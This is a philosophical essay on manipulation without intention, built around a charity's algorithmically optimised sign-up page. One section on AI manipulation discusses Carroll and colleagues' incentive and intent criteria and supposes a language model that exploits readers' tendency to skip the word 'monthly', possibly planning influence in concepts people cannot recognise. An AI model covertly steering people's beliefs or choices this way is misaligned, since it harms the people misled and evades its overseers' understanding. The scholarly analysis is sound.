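Both accounts have trouble with people who are open about what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The teenager's intention is obvious, but many people count nagging as manipulation. Whitfield replies that manipulators need only plausible deniability, though a nagging teenager doesn't seem to have that either.

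### Aims that the influencer does not notice

Kate Manne (2014) argues that people can manipulate others without realising it. Her example is Joan, who gives lavish presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts are plausibly an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Marcia Baron agrees that manipulators may be unaware of their intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that young children sometimes behave manipulatively before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require.

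A philosopher who insists on conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. Even if Manne is right that she does, the example does little to show that the charity manipulates anyone. Joan's unnoticed aim explains why her gifts are so lavish and why they go to those relatives in particular. The behaviour of the charity's staff can be explained without an unnoticed wish to mislead anyone. They knew they wanted sign-ups, and the page is in use because it produced them. Only the program could have been directed at the readers' misunderstanding.

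### Whether the optimiser can supply the intention

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Micah Carroll and three colleagues, distinguishes a system's incentives from its intent. A system has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's decisions, through the relevant features of the world, to its reward. If a path from decision to reward runs through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. The charity's program almost certainly has this incentive, because readers' beliefs about the terms affect whether they sign up. But the path exists whether the page makes those beliefs more accurate or less accurate.

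Carroll and colleagues argue that an incentive to manipulate does not amount to manipulation, because training may never find the behaviour that would earn the most reward, and an untrained system might produce it by chance. They therefore add intent as a criterion. A system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what it does.

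There is no agreed way to measure this kind of intent, but Carroll and colleagues discuss several proposals. Henry Ashton's basic definition has four conditions: the system has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The charity's program arguably meets these conditions for sign-ups. It has other pages to show, it counts sign-ups, its running averages serve as crude forecasts, and sign-ups are its reward. It does not meet them for misreadings because, like the staff, it has no way to observe one.

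Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose a more lenient test, under which a system counts as an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions affected the world differently. The charity's program would pass, because it would move to another page if readers became more careful and the misleading layout stopped bringing in sign-ups. But it would also move if a page that had brought in sign-ups by being clear stopped doing so, so passing the test doesn't show that the program was aiming at a misunderstanding.

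A more capable system could come closer to having an intention. A language model might write in its notes that readers tend to skip the word "monthly", and then design a page around that fact. The notes would be good evidence of intent, but anyone who read them would also learn how the page works. The difficult case is a system that represents the mechanism internally in a form that nobody can interpret. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system may use different concepts from people, who might then not recognise when it is planning to influence someone's state of mind.

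Their other two elements, covertness and harm, concern the person influenced. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, since someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded. Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, such as what a person's preferences would have become without a recommender system, and they note that choosing the comparison involves value judgements. Covertness and harm together still do not make intent unnecessary. A system that is still trying things out might once produce an effect that is covert, harmful and rewarded, and Carroll and colleagues think this would look more like an accident than manipulation.

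Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from the difficulty of finding an intention in a machine. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude that often cannot be found when algorithms select content. Graff concludes that manipulation is the wrong way to analyse many of these cases, and looks for another account of what is troubling about them. Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulative Machines*, compare three ways to keep the word:

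- The conservative view slightly adjusts existing theories that define manipulation by the kind of influence involved.
- The dismissive view holds that it matters little whether machines literally manipulate people, as long as describing them that way helps people to make sense of their dealings with them.
- The ameliorative view holds that people should change the concept so that it makes better sense of machine manipulation. Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour this view.

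Sven Nyholm, in a chapter of the collection edited by Jongepier and Klenk, takes a middle position. He follows Baron in treating manipulativeness as a vice for which the manipulator is responsible, and doubts that any current technology is capable of it. But he thinks a machine can treat people in a "manipulation-like" way, for instance by deceiving them or playing on their needs, just as a robot's face can be emotion-like without any feeling behind it. Nyholm also holds that people and machines can manipulate together, with the machine doing most of the manipulating while people set the goals, monitor the results and decide whether to continue.

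Treating the charity's page as a joint effort between the staff and the program helps to show who is responsible for it, but does not supply the missing intention, because neither aims to cause misunderstanding. The staff want sign-ups and the program counts them, so combining the two only makes the pursuit of sign-ups more effective.

### Purpose without a mind

Biology suggests that something can be unintended without being an accident, contrary to the assumption behind the comparison with the weather. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only the pumping is their function. Larry Wright's 1973 paper *Functions* accounts for the difference by proposing that a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and no one had to intend this.

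Selection by a program can give an influence a function in the same way. The winning page is on the charity's website because it raises sign-ups, whereas storms don't occur because they keep people indoors. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) makes this argument about YouTube's recommendations, whose effect on viewing time is not accidental because the system optimises for engagement.

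Pepp and colleagues build a similar condition into a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention. According to a summary in a Cardiff University post, a feature or behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency is part of the reason why it is there. In the post's example, an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to suggest videos of interest. After training, the algorithm shows extremist propaganda to users of all kinds, including people who find it repulsive but can't look away. The engineer never intended this, but the algorithm recommends the propaganda partly because it holds people's attention in this way. By contrast, the effect on Daniel is no part of the reason why the person he met looks like his former partner.

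An explanation by function can also be more specific than anyone's intentions. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy that sorts balls by letting small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. The charity's search likewise measures only sign-ups, but some property of the winning page produced them. If people signed up because they misread the page's layout, the misreading helps explain why the page is in use, even if nobody ever finds out.

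The definition has some odd results. When the program first tries a misleading layout on a few visitors, the layout isn't manipulative, since it isn't there because of any earlier success. It would become manipulative only after the program had kept it for its results, even if visitors misread it in the same way throughout. A baby's cry also seems to meet both conditions if babies cry as they do because crying has long made adults come running before they have time to think, though few people would say that a newborn manipulates its parents.

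Optimised pages are selected for their effect and storms are not, so we can distinguish them without appealing to a mind. This answers the objection about the weather, but it doesn't identify anyone who can be held responsible for manipulation. According to Cardiff University's post, the algorithm itself is the manipulator, while the company that releases it has the duty to take precautions. Someone who thinks manipulation is by nature a fault in the manipulator will find that division unsatisfying.

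### The three versions of the sign-up page

The table shows how the main accounts apply to the charity in the original example. The charity is open about its aim, and its staff have never considered misleading anyone.

| What manipulation requires | Clearer terms | Misread monthly gift | Eye-catching feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt to induce what the influencer regards as faulty (Mills, Noggle in 1996) | No | No | No |
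| An intention to make people fall short of their reasons (Renzo) | No | No | No |
| A concealed or deniable aim (Belohrad, Whitfield) | No | No | No |
| A deliberate choice of a process that ignores reasons (the looser reading of Gorin) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selection for an effect that bypasses rational decision-making (Pepp and colleagues) | No | Probably | Yes |

The first four accounts each give the same answer for all three versions, because they depend on what the staff know and want, which does not vary. The last account distinguishes between the versions, but does so by dropping the requirement of an intention.

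Suppose the staff later phone some of the new donors and learn that many thought they were giving only once. If the charity keeps the page for the sake of those sign-ups, it is now relying on a belief that it knows is false. Mills and Noggle would have good grounds to call this manipulation from the day of the calls, even though the page is the same and new visitors misread it as earlier ones did. A charity that wanted to avoid the accusation would therefore have a reason not to make the calls.

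## The view that manipulation depends on what happens to the target's reasoning

Donors who misread the terms before the charity's phone calls were in the same position as those who misread them afterwards, whatever the staff knew. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation by what an influence does to the target's thinking. On this view, an influence can be manipulative before anyone understands why it works, just as a mushroom can be poisonous before anyone knows why it makes people ill. Not knowing the mechanism only makes it harder to tell whether the influence is manipulative.

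Philosophers who take this approach disagree about which effect on the target matters.

### Bypassing deliberation

The most literal proposal is that manipulation bypasses the target's rational capacities, changing behaviour without engaging them at all. Gorin describes these as the capacities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against one's own values and preferences, adjust those in light of new information, and act on the result. Pure cases are rather exotic. In a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic named Beth into being a more productive scholar. Subliminal advertising would be another case if it worked as people commonly imagine, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its power as wildly exaggerated.

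Eric Cave extends the idea to unconscious motives. In his example, someone who has grudgingly agreed to see a play mentions the stove halfway to the theatre to trigger a companion's compulsion to check it, and they miss the opening. An innocent remark about the stove would have had the same effect, so on a purely target-based view the speaker's knowledge makes no difference.

Most everyday tactics don't bypass deliberation in this way. Gorin imagines a politician who privately doubts that God exists but quotes scripture to win over religious voters. The tactic works only because the voters reason about what they hear and conclude that he seems to share their values, which gives them grounds to vote for him. The misread monthly gift is similar, because visitors who think they are paying once may consider carefully whether they can afford it.

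### Non-rational influence

A looser proposal is that manipulation brings something other than reasons into the target's deliberation. Joseph Raz writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The looser proposal covers far more cases, including many that few people would call manipulative. A picture of a diseased lung can put someone off smoking without telling them anything new. People dress up for job interviews, although a suit worn once is poor evidence of what they are usually like. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule may rely on the listener's imagination and feelings more than on any fact.

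One response is to count fitting emotions as rational. Fear of lung cancer is a reasonable reaction to a real danger, so a picture that provokes it might give the smoker a reason to quit. But then the theory has to explain which emotional appeals are fitting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is close to the question the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer.

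### Making the target's thinking worse

Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation uses non-rational means that affect the target's deliberation "for the worse". The picture of the lung is not manipulation of this kind if it helps smokers give proper weight to a risk they already knew about.

Gorin uses examples to distinguish several ways that influence can make thinking worse. Officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law interfere directly with people's reasoning, because frightened people give too much weight to safety. In another case, the influencer only exploits an existing weakness. A doctor believes that treating a 90-year-old patient, Ms. Jackson, would waste scarce resources, but Ms. Jackson thinks no treatment is futile if it might extend her life. The doctor truthfully quotes the fatality rate instead of the survival rate, and the framing effect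 leads Ms. Jackson to turn down the treatment, contrary to her own values.

Framing can make a patient's decision worse even if the doctor has never heard of framing effects, but it can also help. Gorin describes a doctor who uses framing to get a severely depressed patient to make a decision that agrees with her own considered judgement. Gorin calls this manipulation but does not consider it wrong. On Hanna's definition it would not be manipulation, because the patient deliberates better than she otherwise would have.

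What counts as "worse" depends on which reasons the target is supposed to follow. Gorin's third example is Jacques, who believes that life would not be worth living without God. His cousin, who stands to inherit from him, gives him the best available arguments for atheism, and Jacques kills himself. Jacques reasoned well by the standard of his own beliefs and values. He went wrong only if there were reasons to live that they left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general difficulty for reason-tracking accounts, because they are hard to evaluate until someone specifies which reasons matter.

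The difficulty doesn't arise for a visitor who misreads the monthly gift, because she misses a fact printed on the page and commits to something that doesn't fit her plans.

### Causing a mistake

In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. His 1996 definition concerned what an influencer attempts to do rather than how the influence works. The mistakes include the faulty beliefs and emotions that the earlier definition covered.

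The words "operates by" matter because a visitor can be mistaken without the mistake being what gets her to sign up. Suppose two visitors sign up for a monthly gift, both thinking they are giving once. One would not have signed up had she known, so the page works on her through her mistake. The other didn't read closely but would have signed up anyway, so the page did not get her sign-up through her mistake.

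Nagging and emotional blackmail are harder to fit into the theory, because people who give in to them often understand the situation. Noggle answers that such pressure works when the target acts akratically, that is, against their own better judgement. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging, while thinking it would be better to refuse, makes a mistake in choosing rather than in believing. Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure works this way. The parent might sensibly judge that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. Cohen and Noggle took up the dispute again in a 2026 debate in the Journal of Practical Ethics.

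### Whose standard decides what counts as a mistake

In their accounts from the 1990s, Mills and Noggle judged whether the target's state of mind was faulty by the influencer's own standards, but Hanna holds that it must be faulty in fact. By Hanna's standard, even the sincere astrologer gives the client a bad reason. In a case from Klenk, Othello's wife really has been unfaithful, but Iago does not know it. He tries to make Othello believe something he thinks is false, and Othello ends up with a true belief. That belief is faulty by Iago's standards but not by Hanna's.

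Anne Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of ideals for such states, in ways that are typically or probably not in that person's interest.

The influencer's standard is little help when nobody understands why the influence works, because the charity has no opinion about the state of mind its page produces. If the page counts as manipulative because it causes a fault, the fault must be real. Werner (2024) argues that even accounts centred on the influencer must consider whether the influencer is right about the recipient's ideal state. If so, an objective standard would be hard to avoid even on those accounts.

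A definition of manipulation can use an objective standard of fault and still require intention. Hanna's definition refers to the *intentional* use of non-rational means. The charity doesn't know that the layout misleads people, so it arguably falls outside this definition. To count the page as manipulative, one has to keep Hanna's objective standard but drop the requirement of intention.

It is also unclear who decides what is objectively a mistake. It is easy to check whether a gift recurs every month, but not whether someone who scrolls past a famine appeal ought to feel guilty. People who disagree about that will also disagree about whether a page that makes that person feel guilty is causing a mistake.

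### Being manipulated without a manipulator

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour. An account of manipulative behaviour describes what manipulators do but leaves open what has happened to their targets. Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant way.

On this account, someone can be manipulated into a true belief. If Othello's wife had been unfaithful, his belief that she was would have been true, but he could still complain about how he came by it. If a bad dream had given him the same belief, nobody would have manipulated him. The account also explains why storms don't manipulate travellers, since a storm wrongs nobody.

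For an attitude to count as manipulated, the injustice must explain why the person has it. Klenk illustrates this with a case from David Enoch. A kidnapper holds a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing except a piano. She starts to play to pass the time and comes to love it. The kidnapping is part of how she developed this passion, but she would have developed it in similar circumstances without any injustice, so the passion isn't manipulated.

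No one needs to intend the injustice, and there may be no identifiable person who caused it. Klenk cites Miranda Fricker's work on people who cannmake sense of their experience because their society has no words for it, as happened to many women who suffered sexual harassment before the term was common. He argues that technology can contribute to injustice similarly, by making some beliefs and actions more likely than others. If people are entitled to the truth, and a recommender system makes them more likely to believe that an election was rigged, a violation of that entitlement may explain their belief.

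Donors are plausibly entitled to terms that an ordinary reader will understand, so Klenk's account probably covers the misread monthly gift. The clearer terms are a slightly awkward case, because Klenk also considers it unjust to choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons. But if donors signed up because they understood the offer, the terms explain their decision better than the charity's carelessness does.

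The account gives some odd results. Klenk discusses road underpasses built so low that they kept certain groups from reaching a public beach, and accepts that the underpasses manipulated those people. Most people would say that the underpasses shut them out. The account also turns much of the dispute about manipulation into a dispute about justice, since people who disagree about justice will disagree about manipulation too.

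### Choices the target would not endorse

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) wanted a standard that people could apply without first settling what an AI system believes or intends. In one of his examples, which closely resembles the charity's situation, a political campaign uses a language model to write individual text messages, and some of them mislead voters without anyone on the staff knowing or intending it.

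Tarsney's definitions rest on what he calls semi-ideal conditions. A person is in semi-ideal conditions for a question or a choice if she:

- has received all the available information that bears on it, where "available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet, and
- has had enough time to think, given how difficult it is.

The target need not reason well or draw the right conclusions. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could approximate them with real people and see what those people think.

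A statement is then *deceptive* about a question if it tends to push the addressee's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. It is *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to push her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions. To endorse something is to judge, from the better-informed position, that it is appropriate for one's actual situation. Tarsney suggests a simple test for choices, on which a statement is manipulative if, in semi-ideal conditions, the addressee would rank what it tends to make her choose below what she would choose without the speaker's intervention.

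Suppose a visitor, Ana, sees the version of the page that people misread. She arrives with no idea whether the charity will take her gift every month, so she gives it a probability of 0.5. The layout leads her eye past the word "monthly", and her estimate falls to 0.1. If she had the terms in front of her and time to read them, her estimate would be close to 1. The page is therefore deceptive, because it has moved her from about 0.5 away from the estimate she would make if informed to about 0.9 away.

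Ana's choice is a separate matter. Without the page she would give nothing (O), and because of it she signs up to give 10 dollars a month (O′). If, on learning the terms, she would think that 120 dollars a year is more than she can spare, she ranks O′ below O, and the page is manipulative with respect to her choice. Another visitor, Ben, misreads the page in the same way but would be happy to give monthly. The page deceives Ben too, but doesn't lead him to a choice he would reject.

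None of this refers to how the layout misleads people. Nobody could tell Ana that even in semi-ideal conditions, because nobody knows. To judge the gift, she only needs to know that the charity will charge her every month.

How many people the page manipulates depends on the baseline. The charity's 12 extra sign-ups come from a comparison with its old page, but Tarsney's baseline is what people would do without any intervention from the speaker. Someone who would have misread both pages isn't among the 12, yet by Tarsney's baseline the new page still leads her into a gift she would reject. The words "tends to" also leave room for dispute, because 948 of every 1,000 visitors give nothing.

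Tarsney deliberately avoids an objective standard, such as whether the addressee ends up doing what is actually good. A system that followed such a standard might exaggerate the psychological benefits of giving to charity in order to make people more generous. If Ana morally ought to give 120 dollars a year, the page might pass a purely objective test, but it fails Tarsney's test if she would not endorse the gift when properly informed.

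Tarsney offers these definitions as a stricter standard for AI-generated content, and accepts that they may cover behaviour people would not ordinarily call manipulative in a human. They therefore can't be refuted by ordinary usage or used to settle what "manipulation" ordinarily means. The definitions apply to linguistic output, so applying them to a page layout extends them slightly. Tarsney thinks much of his discussion plausibly carries over to systems that generate images or video.

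### Real rewards and altered photographs

In the reward-schedule experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, people came to favour one of two options because a program arranged when each would give a reward. The rewards were real, and people learned from them much as they should. If learning from results is part of a person's rational capacities, the program relied on those capacities and didn't literally bypass them.

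Whether people failed to follow their reasons again depends on which reasons count. Given what they had seen, it was sensible at first to prefer the option that had been giving rewards. But the other option carried just as many rewards, and the program placed many of them where people were unlikely to collect them. On Noggle's account, people's likely mistake was to treat the results they had seen as a fair sample of what each option offered. Tarsney gives the example of a news channel that constantly reports crimes by members of one group. Every report may be true, but viewers get a false idea of how often that group commits crimes.

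The experiment also differs in this way from Gorin's case, in which an adviser gives a friend two months of honest advice in preparation for a lie. The friend reasons well from a fair sample of what the adviser has said, so it would be hard to call this manipulation on a view that considers only the target. The program, in contrast, selected the steered players' evidence based on their habits.

Most players would presumably have chosen differently if someone had told them how the program placed the rewards, so the schedule was manipulative by an extended version of Tarsney's test. But Tarsney counts only publicly available information, and during an experiment the people running it may be the only ones who know the rule. An operator could then escape the test by keeping the decisive fact secret. The definition would work better if it also counted whatever the operator knows.

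People shown the altered photographs chose which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like a cat, and faint changes to the pixels shifted their choices slightly. This comes much closer to literal bypassing than the reward schedule does, since no one weighed the altered pixels as a reason. But it is hard to find a mistake in their answers. If one picture really did look slightly more like a cat to someone, that person answered correctly. People also had no time limit, and might well stand by their answers after learning about the changes.

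The researchers leave open whether a similar method could make a politician look more trustworthy. That case would be different, since a voter who trusted the politician because of altered pixels would hold a belief without good grounds. This influence could be objectionable on both Noggle's and Tarsney's accounts, although the mechanism might be the same as with the cat. It is harder to explain on the literal bypassing view why the politician case seems so much worse than the cat case.

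### The objection that ordinary influence is non-rational too

People respond all the time to lighting, tone of voice and the order of a menu. If every such influence were manipulation, calling something manipulative would hardly be a criticism. Hanna, Noggle and Tarsney can reply that, on their accounts, an influence isn't manipulative just because it is non-rational. Hanna requires that it make the target's deliberation worse, Noggle that it involve a mistake, and Tarsney that it move the target away from what they would endorse.

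Neil Levy goes further and denies that such influences are usually non-rational. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, he argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms whose job is to respond to reasons of that kind. In one experiment he discusses, 54% of lung specialists said they would order a scan for a patient with certain symptoms. Among other specialists, who were told that a colleague had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The original researchers saw this as a bias. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs. He suggests that people read default options in a similar way, as implicit recommendations.

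The same idea might apply to the flu-shot texts. One proposed explanation was that "waiting for you" implied that the pharmacy recommended the shot, and people often have good reason to follow a pharmacy's advice.

In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy counts a process as part of reasoning if it "regularly and reliably supports better deliberation". He adds that people can often be confident of this without investigating, when they have good reason to think that a mechanism evolved to process information. But they need to know which mechanism is at work, and with an unexplained influence they don't. Levy's argument therefore shows only that such an influence *might* be giving people reasons.

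An influence can engage a reasoning mechanism and still be harmful. Levy compares bad defaults to lies, which also give people bad reasons without bypassing their reasoning. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), he accepts that some nudges may threaten autonomy in certain circumstances. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, defends a way of understanding the worry that nudges undermine a person's ability to reason well. In Parmer's analysis, a nudge triggers a disposition to decide by a particular rule of thumb. Even a generally useful rule can serve someone badly if a program has found a situation where the rule fails.

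### The objection that nobody could reach a verdict

If manipulation depends on a hidden fact about the target, a charity that doesn't know how its page influences people may not know whether it is manipulating anyone. Someone might object that a standard is useless if people can't tell when they have broken it.

The objection confuses not knowing why an influence works with not knowing what effect it has. Even if nobody knows why a layout makes people overlook a word, it can be easy to find out that they overlooked it. Ten phone calls might be enough, and cancellations after the second payment would strongly suggest it. To apply Noggle's account, the charity needs to know whether a mistake produces the sign-ups, and to apply Tarsney's, it needs to know what donors would endorse with better information. It can discover either without understanding the mechanism, though measuring what people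 would endorse takes some care.

When the misunderstanding comes to light, donors will want refunds for the months before the discovery as well as those after it. A target-based view explains why, because the page was already misleading them. Whether the charity deserves blame for those months depends on what it knew and what it could have checked. Klenk accepts that people may be manipulated without a manipulator to blame, and puts more weight on the duty to prevent such cases.

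The objection is strongest against the view that manipulation literally bypasses deliberation. If an influence never enters deliberation, the target may have nothing to report, and a researcher may find no false belief to correct. Someone would need to know a good deal about the mechanism to show that a button attracted clicks without any thought. An account based on how the influence works is therefore harder to apply to unexplained influence than one based on whether the target made a mistake or a choice they would reject.

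### The three explanations of the charity's page

The table applies each account to the three possible explanations of the extra sign-ups. It leaves out Hanna's requirement of intentional use.

| What manipulation requires | Clearer terms | Misread monthly gift | Eye-catching feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation bypassed altogether | No | No | Yes, if the click completes the gift |
| Non-rational influence on the choice | No | Probably | Yes |
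| Worse deliberation (Hanna) | No | Yes | Only if it crowds out relevant thoughts |
| A mistake that makes the influence work (Noggle in 2025) | No | Yes | Only if the click is a mistake |
| An injustice that explains the behaviour (Klenk) | Probably not | Probably | Unclear |
| A move away from what the target would endorse (Tarsney) | No | Yes, for donors like Ana | Only if donors would reject the gift |

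Clearer terms are not manipulative on any of these accounts, except perhaps Klenk's. The misread monthly gift is manipulative on nearly all of them, starting with the first visitor it misled into giving. On most intention views, the charity does not manipulate anyone until it learns what is happening, and this is the biggest difference between the two approaches. Only the literal bypassing view clearly exempts the misread gift, and it also exempts most ordinary lies, which work by giving people something false to reason from.

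The accounts disagree about the eye-catching feature. It would raise clicks on a page for parking permits too, so it doesn't give people a reason to support this charity. If the button only opens a form, visitors still have to enter an amount and their card details, and the feature does little more than a bright shop sign. If the charity has their card details from an earlier visit and the click completes the payment, the feature comes much closer to producing the gift by itself.

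Even then, Noggle would need to find a mistake, such as donors giving while thinking it would be better not to. Tarsney would ask whether the donors would stand by their gifts once informed, so the same feature could be manipulative on one charity's page and harmless on another's. Learning exactly how the feature catches the eye would not settle their disagreement.

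## Views that rest on what the target knows and agreed to

A donor who clicked because of the eye-catching feature may have made no mistake and may be happy with her gift. If she learned about the charity's search, she could still complain that the page had influenced her in a way she didn't know about, or that nobody had asked her permission to try it on her. Several philosophers define manipulation by what the target doesn't know, which is the subject of the first complaint. The second complaint is about consent, which doctors, lawyers and medical ethicists have debated for decades.

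### Manipulation as hidden influence

An early version of the view comes from the political theorist Alan Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*. As Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, sets it out, A has manipulated B if four things are true:

- A's intervention changes B's tastes or values, what B chooses, or B's reasons for choosing it.
- A restricts or "structures" B's alternatives to make the choice A wants more likely, for instance by withholding information.
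- B doesn't know, or doesn't understand, how A is affecting the choice.
- People would normally hold a moral agent in A's position responsible for the results.

Unexplained influence almost automatically meets the condition that the target doesn't understand how it works. The charity's visitors don't understand how the page affects them, because nobody does. Even readers who benefited from clearer terms may not realise that the layout helped them. If this lack of understanding is enough to make influence manipulative, the condition can't separate a helpful page from a misleading one.

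Alan Strudler offers a narrower condition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks it is sufficient for manipulation that someone changes a person's behaviour by a series of steps that works "only because the person is unaware" of it. The influence must therefore depend partly on the target's ignorance. If a visitor realised that the layout had made her miss the word "monthly", she would look again, and the layout would stop influencing her. But she would have no reason to change her mind if she learned that a new layout had helped her understand the terms.

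Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the most influential version in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulating people as influencing their decisions "intentionally and covertly", by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. An influence is covert if the targets aren't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. Someone can influence people covertly by deceiving them, or by playing on their desires or emotions without their noticing. Susser and colleagues think this covertness explains why people who discover the manipulation feel played, since they find that they didn't understand their own motives when they made the choice.

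The slogan "manipulation is hidden influence" leaves out an intention that the full definition includes. Whether the charity manipulates its visitors depends on what it must intend. It does intend to influence them, and if that is enough, it manipulates them whenever the page's effect is hidden. But Susser and colleagues also speak of "intentionally hidden influence" and call attempted covertness central to manipulation. On this stricter reading, the charity manipulates nobody, even if half its new donors have misread the terms, because it isn't trying to hide anything.

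The words about targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities raise the same problem. In the reward-schedule experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, the program adapted to each player's habits and exploited them very effectively. The researchers meant to steer the players, who couldn't easily have discovered how the program placed the rewards, so the experiment fits most of the definition. But nobody had identified the habits beforehand, so if targeting a vulnerability requires knowing what it is, only the program could have targeted them.

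### What is hidden when nobody knows

Suppose the charity adds a notice at the top of the page: "We tested thousands of versions of this page and kept the one that brings in the most sign-ups. We don't know why it works." A visitor who reads this knows that there is an influence, who is behind it, what it is for and how the charity found it. She also knows as much about the mechanism as the staff do, so it would be odd to accuse them of hiding it from her.

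But on a strict reading of the definition, the influence is still covert. The visitor can't easily find out what is affecting her decision, because nobody can. This reading would make every unexplained influence covert, including many in everyday life. For example, few people could explain why a minor key sounds sad, but using one doesn't make a composer a manipulator.

Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets, and wants to avoid hidden influence, must also disclose the psychological mechanism that makes the pictures effective. Defenders of the view that manipulation is hidden influence answer that people rarely know everything that affects their choices, so they rely on reasonable assumptions. A smoker can guess that health officials put the picture there to inform and frighten people. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for it to turn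 smokers into drinkers, that assumption would be false and the influence would count as hidden.

This is a good answer, so ignorance of the mechanism doesn't by itself make an influence hidden. Visitors to a charity's website can assume that the page is meant to encourage giving, which is true of all three versions. They also assume that a careful charity has laid out its terms so that people will notice the important parts. That assumption is false for the misread version, though no one at the charity intended this. The eye-catching version is harder to judge. People know that designers use bright buttons to attract attention, but they may also assume that a bright button wouldn't cause them to give money.

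An influence can also escape notice without anyone concealing it. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser draws on Martin Heidegger's observation that people using a hammer attend to the nail rather than the hammer, unless the hammer breaks. Similarly, people who are used to a website attend to its text and pictures rather than its design. Susser thinks this habit makes them easy to manipulate, and argues that organisations should be open about both the means and the ends of systems that adapt to their users. The charity can disclose its ends completely but its means only as far as the search, because it cannot explain the psychological part.

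### Manipulation in plain sight

The main objection to these views is that people can manipulate others openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects several cases. In one, from Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a trip to New York and her father repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see exactly what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. In one of Klenk's own cases, Zaire is an expert in targeted advertising who has never planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

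Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the influencer tried to hide the strategy and failed. They argue that once people know someone is trying to influence them, that knowledge becomes an ordinary part of how they decide. Ware similarly denies that a child can manipulate a parent who sees what the child is trying to do. In his view, a parent who gives in and then complains of manipulation is making an excuse.

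This may be fair to some parents, but it doesn't fit Zaire very well. Her knowledge is part of how she decides, and the advertisements still work on her. If manipulation is objectionable because it gets around a person's control over her own decisions, she seems to have the same complaint as someone who never noticed the targeting.

Klenk also objects that, on this view, a salesman hasn't manipulated anyone if the car buyer sees through his flattery, so whether he is a manipulator depends on the buyer's alertness or luck. Klenk thinks this puts the emphasis in the wrong place and invites governments to educate the public instead of restraining the people who exploit it. The argument about luck is weaker than it looks, because whether a theft succeeds can also depend on the victim, and nobody finds that objectionable. A pickpocket whose victim turns round in time has only attempted theft,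 just as the salesman has only attempted manipulation. The worry about policy is more serious, particularly for unexplained influence, since governments can't teach people to recognise a mechanism that nobody has identified.

Some unnoticed influences seem entirely innocent. Klenk mentions a nurse assisting at an operation, whose influence the patient may not notice. This shows only that being unnoticed isn't sufficient for manipulation, which Susser and colleagues can accept because they also require an intention. Intended secrets can be harmless too. In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler (2012) imagine a soldier coming home from Iraq who wants to surprise her husband. At her request, a friend invents a reason to get him to the airport. The friend intentionally hides what is going on, but it is hard to believe that the husband has been wronged.

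### Influence that people value

The philosopher Sarah Buss thinks cases like this are common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes manipulation and deception as "pervasive forms of human interaction which are often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is courtship, in which people create suspense, conceal their doubts and show themselves at their best. Many people who fall in love would not want their partner to have skipped this.

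Buss's wider target is the idea that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to govern her own life. She argues that a manipulated person still makes a choice, and that autonomous people needn't object to every influence of this kind. Martin and Strudler reconstruct the part of her argument that concerns deception:

1. People act autonomously if they make the choice that they see as justified in the circumstances.
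2. Deception doesn't prevent people from making such a choice.
3. So deception doesn't undermine autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

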